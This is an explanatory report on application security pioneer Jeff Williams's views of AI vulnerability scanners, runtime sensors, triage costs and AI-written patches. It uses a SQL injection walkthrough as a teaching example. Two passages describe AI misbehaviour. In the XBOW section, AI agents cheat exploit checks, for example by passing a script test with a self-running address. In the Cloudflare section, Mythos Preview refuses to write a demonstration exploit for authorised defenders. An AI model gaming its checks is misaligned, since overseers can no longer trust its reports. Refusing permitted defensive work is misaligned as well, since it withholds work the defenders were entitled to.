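# Jeff Williams on AI tools for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

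## Who Jeff Williams is and which tools are in question

Jeff Williams specializes in application security, the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. He thinks the new AI tools for finding vulnerabilities are a real technical advance but will not make software much safer if companies use them the way they use their current tools. Companies already know of more vulnerabilities than they fix, so finding more of them faster mostly adds to the backlog, unless evidence from the running application shows which ones an attacker could use. He would rather use AI earlier, to design software with fewer flaws, and have every company block attacks on its running software in the meantime.

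Williams set most of this out in Techstrong TV's *AI Can Find Every Vulnerability*, an interview from April 2026. He said the progress excited him as a long-time penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their software), but he doubted the economics. In the estimates he had seen, AI discovery cost about as much as a human tester and 40 or 50 times as much as conventional tools. He compared the search to Bitcoin mining, since each find costs more than the last, and said some vulnerabilities stay hidden because nobody will pay to reach them. His larger complaint was that security teams keep finding and fixing flaws and are "too busy feeding the hamster wheel" to do the design work that would prevent them.

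### From OWASP to Contrast Security

Williams helped start and later chaired OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free guidance and tools. He created the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious kinds of risk in web applications, which many companies treat as a minimum standard. OWASP's biography of him for its 2026 US conference also credits him with WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable application for teaching, and with ASVS, a standard for checking how secure an application is. He founded Aspect Security, a consultancy, and then Contrast Security, where he is chief technology officer.

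Williams also uses the Top 10 to show how little has changed. In the April interview he said that the average application still has 25 or 30 vulnerabilities, the same number as when he and his colleagues wrote the list in 2002. He made the same comparison in *OWASP and the Evolution of App/API Security*, a set of slides for a 2024 talk, under the heading "Nothing has changed!" and credited a Contrast report. Contrast did not exist in 2002, so the 2002 figure must come from another source. The current figure also varies. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, relays a Contrast count of 106 findings per application in code written in-house, though Contrast may be counting differently there. The safer claim is that the number has not gone down, and Williams blames the market for that. In his slides, he calls software a "market for lemons", an economist's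 term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so will not pay extra for good ones.

Contrast sells the two things Williams says AI scanners lack: sensors that show what happens inside a running application, and software that blocks attacks there. It also sells SmartFix, an automatic repair tool he discussed in TechNadu's *Why Runtime Insight, Not Just Scans, Unlocks Real AppSec Protection*. He stands to gain if customers agree with him, which is a reason to check his claims against outside evidence but does not refute them. Anthropic, the AI company whose scanners he mostly discusses, has the opposite interest because it sells them.

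It is easy to confuse Williams's statements with his company's. His own words come from interviews, talks and columns. The podcast episode *AI-Powered AppSec, OWASP Origins, and Anthropic's "Mythos" Model*, from Cybersecurity Today, covers much the same ground as the Techstrong interview, though its published notes paraphrase him. Williams endorsed Contrast Security's research report *AppSec Overflow 2026* (2026), but its figures are measurements the company took inside live applications. Contrast Security's *Claude Fable 5*, a post on Anthropic's June model, is marketing. Jake Milstein, the company's vice president of corporate marketing and communications, wrote it, and its stronger phrases are his, not Williams's.

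### One query, four kinds of tool

Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by customer name. The program takes whatever the person typed and joins it onto a database query:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
database.executeQuery(query)
```

If a user types `Smith`, the database returns Smith's orders. If the user types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early. The rest becomes part of the command and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order in the shop. This is called SQL injection, after the language the query is written in. The usual fix is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

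Static analysis (SAST) searches the source code without running it. A typical tool has a rule that treats anything a visitor types as untrusted and `executeQuery` as dangerous, and looks for a path from one to the other with no cleaning step in between. The rule works well on these two lines, but less well when `name` first passes through a large library that the tool cannot follow. *Static Analysis Tools Concepts* (2025), a University of Wisconsin teaching chapter, covers the graphs of control flow and data flow that some tools use.

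Outside testing, or dynamic analysis (DAST), checks the running website without looking at its code. The tool sends strings like the one above to the site and examines the responses. A page full of other people's orders reveals the flaw, and a database error may too. The tester then knows that the search box is vulnerable but not which line of code to change. If the tool cannot log in as staff, it cannot reach the search box.

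Runtime instrumentation puts sensors inside the application, to record which code runs and what data reaches it. Williams's 2024 slides show how this works for a database query. Contrast inserts one extra line at the top of the library's `executeQuery` function, so that every query goes through a check before it runs. The check has two parts:

- If the query contains untrusted data, the sensor reports a vulnerability to the developer, with the exact line of code, the full query and the web request that led to it.
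- If the query contains an attack, the sensor reports the attempt and raises an error, and the query never runs.

The first part needs no attacker. An ordinary search for Smith during testing triggers it, because the name reaches the query by an unsafe route. The second part is runtime protection, which Contrast sells as Application Detection and Response (ADR). The method's weakness is that a sensor records only what runs, so it reports nothing about the order page if no tester or user ever opens it.

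An AI scanner gives the source code to a large language model. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that traces how data moves and how components interact, as a human researcher would, whereas older tools match known patterns. The model then re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it. In the shop's code, it could follow `name` through several files, find a helper function that rejects anything but letters, and drop the finding. It could also find a problem that no injection rule covers, such as any logged-in customer being able to open the staff search and read other people's orders. Anthropic says rule-based tools often miss this kind of flaw, called broken access control.

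All of that still happens in the source code. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that security failures often come from configuration, authentication and infrastructure, which a tool reading source code cannot observe. CSIS, which does not sell sensors, is making an objection close to Williams's own.

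The same query illustrates the terms used in the rest of the argument. If the helper function rejects everything but letters and a scanner reports SQL injection anyway, the report is a false positive, a reported vulnerability that isn't real. If there is no helper function, and a tool loses track of `name` inside a library and reports nothing, the result is a false negative, a real vulnerability that the tool misses. Triage means deciding which findings are real and which to fix first. Reachability is whether an attacker's input can get to the vulnerable code in the application as deployed. For example, the query may be unsafe but unreachable because it belongs to a page that the shop switched off last year.

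People do not distinguish false positives from unreachable flaws, and error rates for AI scanners depend on where one draws the line. *Why half your AI SAST findings are wrong* describes a scanner that flags a query like this one without detecting that a gateway three layers up filters the input first. The piece treats the finding as simply wrong. But the query is still unsafe, and someone could later change the gateway or connect a second program that bypasses it. A sensible team might give the finding low priority and leave it on the list.

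### What Williams said about scanners in 2015

Williams was making these objections before language models could do this work. In *Why It's Insane To Trust Static Analysis*, a column for the security news site Dark Reading, Williams (2015) answered an executive at HP Fortify, a maker of static analysis tools. He wrote that these tools produce thousands of false alarms, each of which takes between ten minutes and several hours to track down. Even at ten minutes each, a thousand false alarms would take one person about a month. He also complained that the tools lose track of data inside libraries and stop analyzing code without warning when it gets too complicated, so nobody knows which parts went unexamined. On the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of over 21,000 test cases, the best static tools scored in the low 30s out of 100.

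Williams thought static analysis was good at finding flaws that sit in a single line, such as a password written into the code, and Contrast's product used it for those. He thought runtime analysis was better at finding injection flaws because it could follow real data.

Williams can't easily be accused of inventing his objections to meet a new competitor, because he had already made them in the column. But he also recommended Contrast's product there as the remedy, based on a benchmark from an organisation he had chaired for eight years. Only some of his argument applies to AI scanners. Older tools handled frameworks badly because their makers had to write the rules in advance, whereas a language model can often work out what an unfamiliar library does by reading it. The work of triage depends on how many false positives a given scanner produces, and scores from 2015 can't establish that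 for tools built on language models. In *Conquering Castle Envy*, slides for an OWASP talk, Williams (2025) kept to the same position, urging colleagues to instrument their applications and "leave the theoretical world behind".

### The tools of 2026

Three Anthropic announcements, less than four months apart, started the current argument. The first came on 20 February 2026, when the company released Claude Code Security to some business customers as a limited preview. The tool scans a codebase and suggests repairs, and a person must approve each one. Anthropic said its researchers had already used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The announcement alarmed investors. According to CSIS, the software supply chain company JFrog lost nearly 25% of its value that day, and the security company CrowdStrike lost around 11% on the next trading day.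 CSIS judged this an overreaction, because a tool that examines code before release does a different job from one that catches intruders in live systems. Williams appeared with the industry analyst James Berthoty in a Contrast Security webinar about the new scanner, *Claude, AI SAST, and the Future of Application Security*.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that this one had already found thousands of serious ones. Through the project, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could start repairs before attackers had anything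 similar. Williams was discussing this news in his April interview.

Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported it as the first Mythos-class model open to the public. AWS (2026) describes its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, as the same model without the safety classifiers, which filter what users may ask for. Milstein's post for Contrast Security announced that frontier vulnerability discovery "just became cheap, fast and widely available", but it also explains that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the Mythos-class model's security capability is unavailable to the public.

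On 21 August, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plans run its scanner, Claude Security, on Mythos 5, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive findings and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model directly, and a person must approve every repair. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In October, Anthropic widened the programme through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions. The scanner now runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that this model scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

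These releases weaken what Williams said in April about cost. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much. If a scan used the same number of tokens as before, his multiple of 40 or 50 would shrink to between 13 and 16. Contrast's own tests also suggest a lower cost. Markovic puts an AI scan of two million lines of code at around $315, although a scan at that price may be much shallower than the searches Williams had in mind.

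Williams has not withdrawn the estimate, but his tone has changed. His September remarks, in Smith's *OWASP Founder Jeff Williams* (2026), concern a separate problem, how to limit what AI agents can do once they have access to databases or money. His August remarks bear directly on scanners. He told Markovic that security teams had spent twenty years racing to find and fix each vulnerability before an attacker found it, and that "AI ended that race, and defenders lost it." In April he had said he did not know whether such expensive discovery would change very much. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless prices fell far enough between April and August, or unless price never mattered much to attackers, who need only one good flaw to break in.

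## Finding vulnerabilities: false positives and missing context

Defenders have to triage every finding a scanner returns. Williams objects to AI scanners mainly because they produce more findings without helping anyone sort them.

### Williams's case for context

In TechNadu's *Finding More Vulnerabilities Won’t Fix AppSec’s Biggest Challenge*, Williams was asked about AI scanners that disagree over the same code. He said tools already produce findings faster than a team can triage them, so the bottleneck "was trust" and never discovery.

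Most teams sort their findings by CVSS base score, a standard severity rating from 0 to 10. Williams says these scores assume a reasonable worst case for almost every factor, so too many flaws are rated critical and the label stops being useful. A flaw that is an emergency in one application can be unreachable in another. In his 2025 interview with TechNadu, he described a SQL injection that a static tool rates critical. If an attacker would need administrator rights to use it, and nobody has yet found or attacked it, Contrast lowers the score.

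He wants a score to draw on four kinds of context. For the shop's order search they would be:

- Vulnerability context, or what the flaw is. The search pastes typed text into a database query.
- Architectural context, or where the flaw sits and whether anyone can reach it when the application runs. Only logged-in staff can open the page.
- Threat context, or whether anyone is targeting that path.
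- Business context, such as whether the flaw exposes sensitive data. The orders include customers' names and addresses.

Williams thinks teams can set aside most of their backlog by checking reachability, meaning whether runtime evidence shows that an attacker's input reaches the vulnerable code. On Techstrong TV he said, without giving a source, that 95% of findings can't really be exploited. He also thinks each finding should show the actual request, the reachable path and the data at risk, so that a person can check it. Confirmed and rejected findings then feed into a model of the company's applications, which improves later judgments. SRLabs, a security consultancy, similarly reports from its audits that almost all AI output still needs an expert to review reachability, context and impact.

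The weak point in the argument is the word "never". If a sensor records no request carrying untrusted text into the query for six months, that shows only that nobody has sent one yet, and attackers look for requests that other people don't send. A recorded request does prove that the path exists, so runtime evidence is much better for confirming findings than for dismissing them, but only dismissals shrink a backlog. A team can safely ignore a flaw in a page it has taken off the server, but it knows this because its deployment records show the page was removed, not because the page gets no traffic.

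### The Contrast Labs tests

Contrast Security's evidence about AI scanners is in *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which was written by the company's chief information security officer, David Lindner, not by Williams. Lindner's team tried three approaches. The first was a simple scan that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 basic instructions, roughly what an analyst might put together as a side project. The second was a multi-agent scan that used the same model but assigned a specialized agent to each class of vulnerability. The third was the beta version of Claude Security, running on Claude Opus 4.7.

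The team ran the simple scan on an enterprise application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Contrast assumed that an engineer paid $72 an hour would spend half an hour on each finding, at a cost of $36. Triaging every finding would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. Nobody would triage all 3,560, and Lindner concedes that many are not worth it. But triaging only the 1,000 high-severity findings would still cost $36,000, over 100 times as much as the scan.

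Contrast did not finish a multi-agent scan of the large application because of the expense. From partial results, it estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model charges, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. It concluded that smarter AI only shifts the costs.

All three scanners did run on a second application, which has 50,000 lines of Java. The last two columns below were calculated for this report by applying Contrast's figure of $36 per finding to the counts it published.

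| Scanner | Findings | Scan | Triage at $36 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scan (Sonnet 4.6) | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Multi-agent scan (Sonnet 4.6) | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
| Claude Security (Opus 4.7) | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The better-built scan is by far the cheapest, which is hard to reconcile with Lindner's conclusion. His conclusion depends on Contrast's high estimate for scanning the large application. Scaling up the $50 scan by lines of code gives $1,800 for 1.8 million lines, but Contrast expects 24 to 59 times that. Contrast ran the simple scan on both applications, and on the large one it cost about three times what the same scaling predicts. Large codebases may well be harder for a multi-agent scan, but nobody has shown what such a scan actually costs.

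The table omits the cost of missed flaws, but including it would hardly help the simple scan, which missed Contrast's two clearest true positives. These were an authorization bypass and an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw that lets a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in the request. The multi-agent scan and Claude Security caught both. Lindner agrees with Anthropic that rule-based tools struggle with such flaws, so he recommends AI scanning during development.

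Contrast's best-known result is that the three scanners agreed on only 5% of findings. It counted 59 different findings, of which 42 came from one scanner alone and 3 from all three. The other 14 must have come from two scanners each, so the scanners' lists should total 79 entries, but the table shows 63. Even ignoring the count of 42, 59 different findings with three of them reported three times would need at least 65 entries. Lindner may have taken the overlap from a different run, but he doesn't mention one.

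Low agreement between the scanners would prove little about their accuracy even if the counts were right. The multi-agent scan returned 8 findings and the simple scan 36, so the two could have agreed on at most 8 of 36, or 22%, however accurate they were. Scanners can also disagree because each has found real flaws that the others missed. Contrast's engineers triaged every high and critical finding on the small application and found many false alarms and some flaws in dead code. The company did not publish a false-positive rate, which would have been better evidence than agreement.

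The study is also limited because Contrast sells the alternative and chose two applications that had already been through years of static, runtime and penetration testing. This made the test demanding, but it also left few real flaws to find, which raises the share of false alarms. Anthropic has also moved its scanner to newer models since the study.

### Do the same findings come back?

Contrast repeated its scans of the 50,000 lines three times. With Sonnet, 6 of roughly 35 different findings (17%) appeared in every run, and about half appeared only once. With Opus, 7 of roughly 28 (25%) appeared in every run. Lindner attributes the variation to language models drawing each answer as a fresh sample from a probability distribution. He gives no repeat figures for the multi-agent scan.

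*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers, who work for Snyk, a seller of static analysis, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own tool also reports, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models' extra findings were far less consistent, with 80 of 161 appearing only once. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting produced only five extra findings, all of which appeared in more than one run. Small applications are easier to search exhaustively than 50,000 lines, but variation on the scale Contrast saw is evidently not inherent to every model.

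Teams can also use the variation between scans. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, by a system that judges some findings several times within one run. Of the findings supported by several judgments, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those supported by only one. Three runs together found about three quarters of what all ten found. A team could scan three times, at three times the price, and start with the findings that recur.

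Contrast tried having AI sort the findings instead. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A jury of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 confirmed 14.9%, but Contrast's engineers then judged half of the findings that got through to be false. If that means half of the confirmed findings, the jury confirmed about 39 real flaws, compared with the 6 findings Claude confirmed alone.

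In *Flaw And Order*, a talk at Black Hat Europe in 2025, CyberArk Labs researcher Kosman reported getting better results from a model by asking it narrower questions. Kosman gave the model warnings from the static tool CodeQL and let it look up any function it needed. Before giving a verdict, the model had to answer set questions, such as where the program declares a variable and whether its size ever changes. For one rule, CodeQL raised 189 warnings and the model kept 16, two of which were real. Across four rules, the model cut false positives by 50% to 91%. Fourteen false alarms out of 16 is still a poor ratio, but at Contrast's rate an engineer could check all 16 in a day. Kosman's slides do not include the number of real flaws the model threw out.

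### What the false findings were missing

Lindner's worked example of missing context is a finding that the simple scan rated as a critical SQL injection. Stripped down, the code is:

```
GET_KEY = "select name, value from my_tb where name = '%s'"
MASTER_KEY_NAME = "MASTER_KEY"
query = String.format(GET_KEY, MASTER_KEY_NAME)
```

The last line pastes text into the query, as the shop's order search does. But here the text is always `MASTER_KEY`, a constant in the code that no user can change, so the finding is a false positive.

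The model's mistake is visible without running the application, because the constant is a few lines above the query in the same file. Lindner, however, says the model went wrong because it lacked the full context of the running application. The other critical finding he describes can also be ruled out from the code alone, because the query already sent its command and its values separately. In both cases the model recognized a pattern that looked like an injection but did not check where the text came from.

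Tal and colleagues found models doing this repeatedly. One of their test applications has a function called `dbQuery` that prints its input and returns an empty list without querying a database. All 25 model runs reported SQL injection there, so a repeatable finding can still be false. In another application, all 25 runs reported an injection that Snyk's own tool had missed and that was probably real.

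Evidence from larger projects also suggests that most false positives come from misreading code. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sampled 6,442 warnings on 24 open-source projects. The warnings came from Claude Code, Codex, five research tools built on language models and four conventional analyzers. The researchers judged 5,896 of them false, or about 92%, using Codex to label the warnings and people to check samples. The best tools had false rates of 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. In 3,734 of the false warnings, the tool had misclassified some point in the program, and in another 861 it had failed to trace what happens between functions. Most of the information needed to avoid these mistakes is, in principle, available in the source code.

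Older tools set a low standard for false positives. Red Hat analysts labelled about 8,000 static analysis findings by hand and found that roughly 80% were false. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reported a false positive rate of 86% for Claude Code, using a model from that year.

Giving a model more code does not always help. In Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era*, a tester gave a small local model traces of how data moved between files, and the results did not change. Telling the model which built-in functions are dangerous led it to find a real flaw that it had missed every time, but also produced a couple more false positives. Kosman likewise needed the set questions even after giving the model all the relevant code.

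Williams's four kinds of context solve different problems. A scanner that analyzed code more thoroughly could avoid many false positives without any sensor, but it couldn't determine from the code whether someone is attacking the order page this week, or how much the shop would lose if the orders leaked.

### Proof by exploitation

A scanner can also address the complaint about trust by attacking a test copy of the application and showing that the attack worked. In the 2025 Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt described how the security company XBOW does this.

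He began by explaining why accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 100 who are not, so a positive result means only about a 1% chance of illness. Vulnerabilities are rare too. If only one code location in 10,000 is vulnerable, a scanner that is right about 99% of locations will produce mostly false alarms.

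XBOW therefore asks the model for evidence that ordinary non-AI code can check, rather than asking it whether a finding is real. For the shop, XBOW could plant a long random string in the database, where no visitor should be able to read it. If the AI agent returns the string, it has broken in. Without access to the database, XBOW can ask the agent for two web requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and the other five. The checking program sends both and times the replies. If the delays match the requested waits, the database is running commands typed into a search box.

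XBOW ran this method on applications published on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk and had about 650 more waiting. The checks needed care because the agents found ways to cheat. One agent passed a check for running a script on a target site by submitting a web address that ran the script by itself.

Newer models do more of this unaided. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes running Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model writes code to trigger a suspected bug, compiles it, runs it, and revises its theory if nothing happens. Cloudflare found that this greatly reduced the time it spent checking whether findings were real, though it gives no false-positive rate. For flaws in shared libraries, it added a step in which an agent checks whether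 an outsider's input can reach the flaw through each program that uses the library. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage and so agrees with Williams about reachability, but its agent works from source code and needs no sensors.

This kind of proof includes an actual request, a path that has been shown to work, and often some stolen data, which is most of the evidence Williams wanted in a finding. An attacking agent also has an advantage over a passive sensor because it creates unusual requests itself instead of waiting for someone to send them.

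Testing an exploit on a copy of the system may not show what would happen on the live one, because the copy may lack the gateway that filters requests in production or have a login page configured differently. A working exploit also does not show whether anyone is attacking the real site, or which of 50 proven flaws would hurt the business most. If an exploit fails, the code may still be unsafe. The agent may also decline to attempt one. Mythos Preview once confirmed several serious memory bugs for Cloudflare and then refused to write a demonstration exploit.

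Dolan-Gavitt also lists flaws that are hard to check automatically, including IDOR and errors in business logic. A program can't easily tell whether one user was supposed to see another's record. Contrast's two clearest true positives were of this type, so AI scanners did best on flaws that are among the hardest to prove by machine. XBOW did find an authorization bypass in the project management system Redmine, but only after people had planted secrets where ordinary users shouldn't see them.

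### How accurate is runtime testing?

Williams told TechNadu in 2025 that Contrast's false-positive rate is below 1%, because it reports only vulnerabilities it has observed in running code. He cited no test to support this claim about his own company's product. Contrast Security also advertises a score of 100% on the OWASP Benchmark, compared with 33% for the best static tool and 18% for the best outside testing tool.

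The benchmark overstates how well runtime tools perform. Veracode (2015), a competitor that was also reselling Contrast's product, pointed out that the benchmark comes with a script that exercises every input form in the application. Real test suites leave parts of an application untested, so Veracode suggested multiplying runtime scores by realistic coverage, using 65% as an example. That would lower Contrast's score to 65, still about twice the static score it quotes. ShiftLeft, another vendor, later claimed a score of 75 for its own static tool on a newer version of the benchmark. ShiftLeft says the problem with analyzing running software is false negatives, not false positives.

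The best independent evidence suggests that runtime tools have trouble with both. In *Comparing Effectiveness and Efficiency of Interactive Application Security Testing (IAST)*, Seth, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) tried two commercial runtime tools on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They do not name the tools, so it is unclear whether Contrast's was one of them. After 131 scripted tests, 50% of one tool's alerts were true and 34% of the other's, far below 99%. The researchers counted an alert as true if they could exploit the flaw or if the code had no safeguard against it. That generous rule also helps explain why static tools reached 98% on the same application.

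The runtime tools found 91 distinct vulnerabilities, including 52 that no other method had found. For comparison, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) reported 823 found by static tools and 23 by outside testing tools. The labour figures give Williams some support. Reviewers confirmed 2.14 vulnerabilities an hour from the runtime alerts, compared with 1.17 from the static ones, so runtime testing made better use of their time despite the many false alarms. However, these results come from one application and two tools, and the products have had several years to improve.

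Contrast Security's *Debunking IAST myths* answers the complaint about coverage. Some of the company's checks, such as those for embedded passwords and bad configuration, work on code that no test has exercised. The product also shows which of an application's routes the tests have covered. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) found that static tools also miss many vulnerabilities, with more false negatives than false positives on Java code.

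AI scanners also miss parts of an application, and these gaps can be harder to notice. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models working alone miss up to 90% of endpoints, the addresses where an application accepts requests. At Include Security, a default setting cut off the two largest source files before the model could read them, and the tool recorded a clean scan. If a team keeps a list of routes its tests have never visited, it can use that list to decide where to run an AI scanner next.

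## Fixing vulnerabilities: AI-written repairs and prevention

Williams thinks application security fails mostly at fixing vulnerabilities. His main evidence is the gap between how many teams find and how many they fix.

### How fast the backlog grows

In September 2025, Williams told TechNadu that teams found 17 new vulnerabilities per application per month and fixed 11, for a net gain of 6. He appears to have swapped the last two numbers. Contrast Security's July press release (2025) and its *Contrast Report* (2025) both give 17 new vulnerabilities and 6 fixes, and Williams gave the net gain as 11 in CoderLegion's *Devs fix only 6 vulnerabilities monthly while facing 17 new ones*. By Contrast's figures, the backlog was growing almost twice as fast as he said in September.

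The number of vulnerabilities per application can't have grown by 11 a month for long. At that rate, an application that started with none would have 132 after a year and nearly 400 after three, but Contrast's 2026 count is 106. Perhaps 2025 was an unusual year, or teams remove many vulnerabilities in ways the fix rate doesn't include, such as deleting old code.

Contrast Security's 2026 figures are 22 serious vulnerabilities per application, 3.4 fixes a month and an average of 92 days to fix a critical flaw. Its 2025 figures were 30 serious vulnerabilities, 6 fixes a month and 84 days. Repair got slower but the number of serious flaws fell, which may only mean that Contrast measured a different mix of applications. The 22 is a count at one moment, so comparing it with the monthly fixes doesn't show how fast the number is growing. At 3.4 fixes a month, a team would need over two and a half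 years to clear all 106 findings, even if no new ones appeared.

These numbers come from applications that Contrast monitors, so their owners already have the runtime evidence Williams recommends. He told TechNadu in 2025 that most teams could clear their backlog in a few weeks with Contrast and then keep it at zero. In CoderLegion, he gave the example of BMW, which he said had effectively eliminated its backlog and cut its average repair time to one day. Even if BMW did this, the average Contrast customer clearly hasn't. Some may use the sensors only to block attacks, or may not have turned on automatic repair.

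Other sources give very different repair times:

- Veracode's 2025 average, which Contrast quotes, was 252 days, up 47% in five years.
- Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), a study of 1.3 million applications with Veracode, found that the best teams fix half their flaws in five weeks and the slowest quarter take more than a year.
- In a survey that Palo Alto Networks' *An Inside Look into ASPM* describes, half of organisations said they fix critical application problems within a week.

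The survey answers are self-reported and cover only critical problems, which explains some of the difference. Some companies in Cyentia's data fix vulnerabilities in weeks, which suggests that slow repair at many others is a choice or a failure of organisation.

Williams's largest backlog figure is the hardest to believe. He told TechNadu that the average enterprise has 1.1 million untriaged vulnerabilities. At 106 per application, an enterprise would need more than 10,000 applications to reach that total, but Markovic reports that companies with over 5,000 employees run several hundred. Flaws in third-party libraries, which aren't counted in the 106, would have to make up nearly all of the difference.

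### AI-written code

AI also adds to the backlog by writing software. In Contrast Security's early-2025 video *How AI-generated code impacts application layer security*, Williams said he suspected AI-written code was "roughly equivalent" in security to human code, because models are trained on human code, flaws included. He and Milstein then discussed a hypothetical case in which AI wrote code that was twice as secure but produced twice as much of it, so the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

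If a team triples its output and makes mistakes at the old rate, its 17 new vulnerabilities a month do become 51, with the same people to fix them. The assumption that the error rate will stay the same is weaker. Williams offered it as a suspicion, and he was talking about the models of early 2025. A model that learned from flawed code also need not keep making mistakes at the human rate, because its developers can train it further on security tests, and a company can have one model check another's code.

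### How SmartFix writes a repair

Williams's answer to the backlog is to have AI write the repairs as well. In Contrast's product, Contrast Security's *Contrast AI SmartFix* and Contrast Security's *Set up Contrast AI SmartFix* describe a process that would work like this for the shop's order search:

1. A sensor reports the SQL injection, with the line of code, the web request and the route the customer's name took to the database.
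2. SmartFix starts inside GitHub, where the shop keeps its code, either on a schedule or when someone launches it. It sends the details to a language model of the shop's choosing.
3. The model changes the code and tries to write a security test for the change.
4. SmartFix builds the application, using a command that should also run the shop's existing tests. If the build fails, the model can try again, up to six times by default.
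5. SmartFix opens a pull request, a proposed code change, and a developer decides whether to merge it.

The new code might be:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
database.executeQuery(query, name)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name, which the code now sends to the database separately. The security test could enter `x' OR '1'='1` in the search box and check that no orders come back.

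SmartFix handles only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. It excludes cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request, because the repair often requires changing how programs communicate. By default, it keeps at most five pull requests open at once. It can also work from static analysis alone, but then the model gets a file and line number without the runtime evidence that Williams considers so important.

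GitHub sells a similar tool. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a fix, reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert has gone, and then opens a pull request. Contrast's instructions mention the build and the tests but no such rerun. However, a sensor in the test environment could also confirm a fix, because an ordinary search for Smith would trigger it again if the patch had failed.

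The speed claims for SmartFix come from companies selling it. IBM, a Contrast partner, says that a job that once took eight or nine hours to verify now takes three minutes. This compares the time to check a vulnerability with the time to generate a pull request, and leaves out the developer's review. Contrast Security's *AI Security Remediation Graph*, another post by Milstein, claims that customers cut repair times by up to 87%, "from months to hours", but taking 87% off the 92-day average leaves 12 days. The post also claims that runtime context raises the accuracy of fixes from 40% to over 90%, without explaining how anyone measured it. Contrast shows each customer how many SmartFix pull requests their own developers merged, and the merge rate across all customers would be much better evidence.

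### Do AI patches work?

A security patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) adds a third concern, resistance to incomplete fixes.

An incomplete fix is easy to write. A model could patch the shop's code to reject any name that contains `' OR '1'='1`. The security test would pass, but an attacker could type `' OR '2'='2` instead. Another model's patch might reject every quotation mark, which would block the attack but also stop staff from finding orders by a customer called O'Brien. If the shop's tests search only for Smith, both patches pass. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) warns about the first mistake, in which a patch passes the available tests but leaves the vulnerability in place.

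AI-written patches seem to fail more often at removing the vulnerability than at keeping the program working. *Why LLMs Fail*, a study from March 2026, reports that only 79 of the AI-written security patches it tested, or 24.8%, were fully correct. Just over half failed on both security and functionality. The researchers scored security as pass or fail, using an input known to trigger the flaw, and about 25% of the patches passed. They scored functionality from 0 to 1, and the patches averaged 0.832. Nearly every patch that stopped the exploit also kept the program working, so the models rarely had to break a program to make it safe. They usually failed because they chose the wrong repair.

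A patch that stops one known exploit may not stop its variants, so 24.8% may be too high. But the study predates Mythos Preview and later models, and a patching system can do more than ask a model for one answer. *PatchIsland* (2026) coordinates several AI agents and draws on 92 vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automatic finding and patching. Each vulnerability comes with an input that triggers it, so a system can discard failed patches before a developer sees them.

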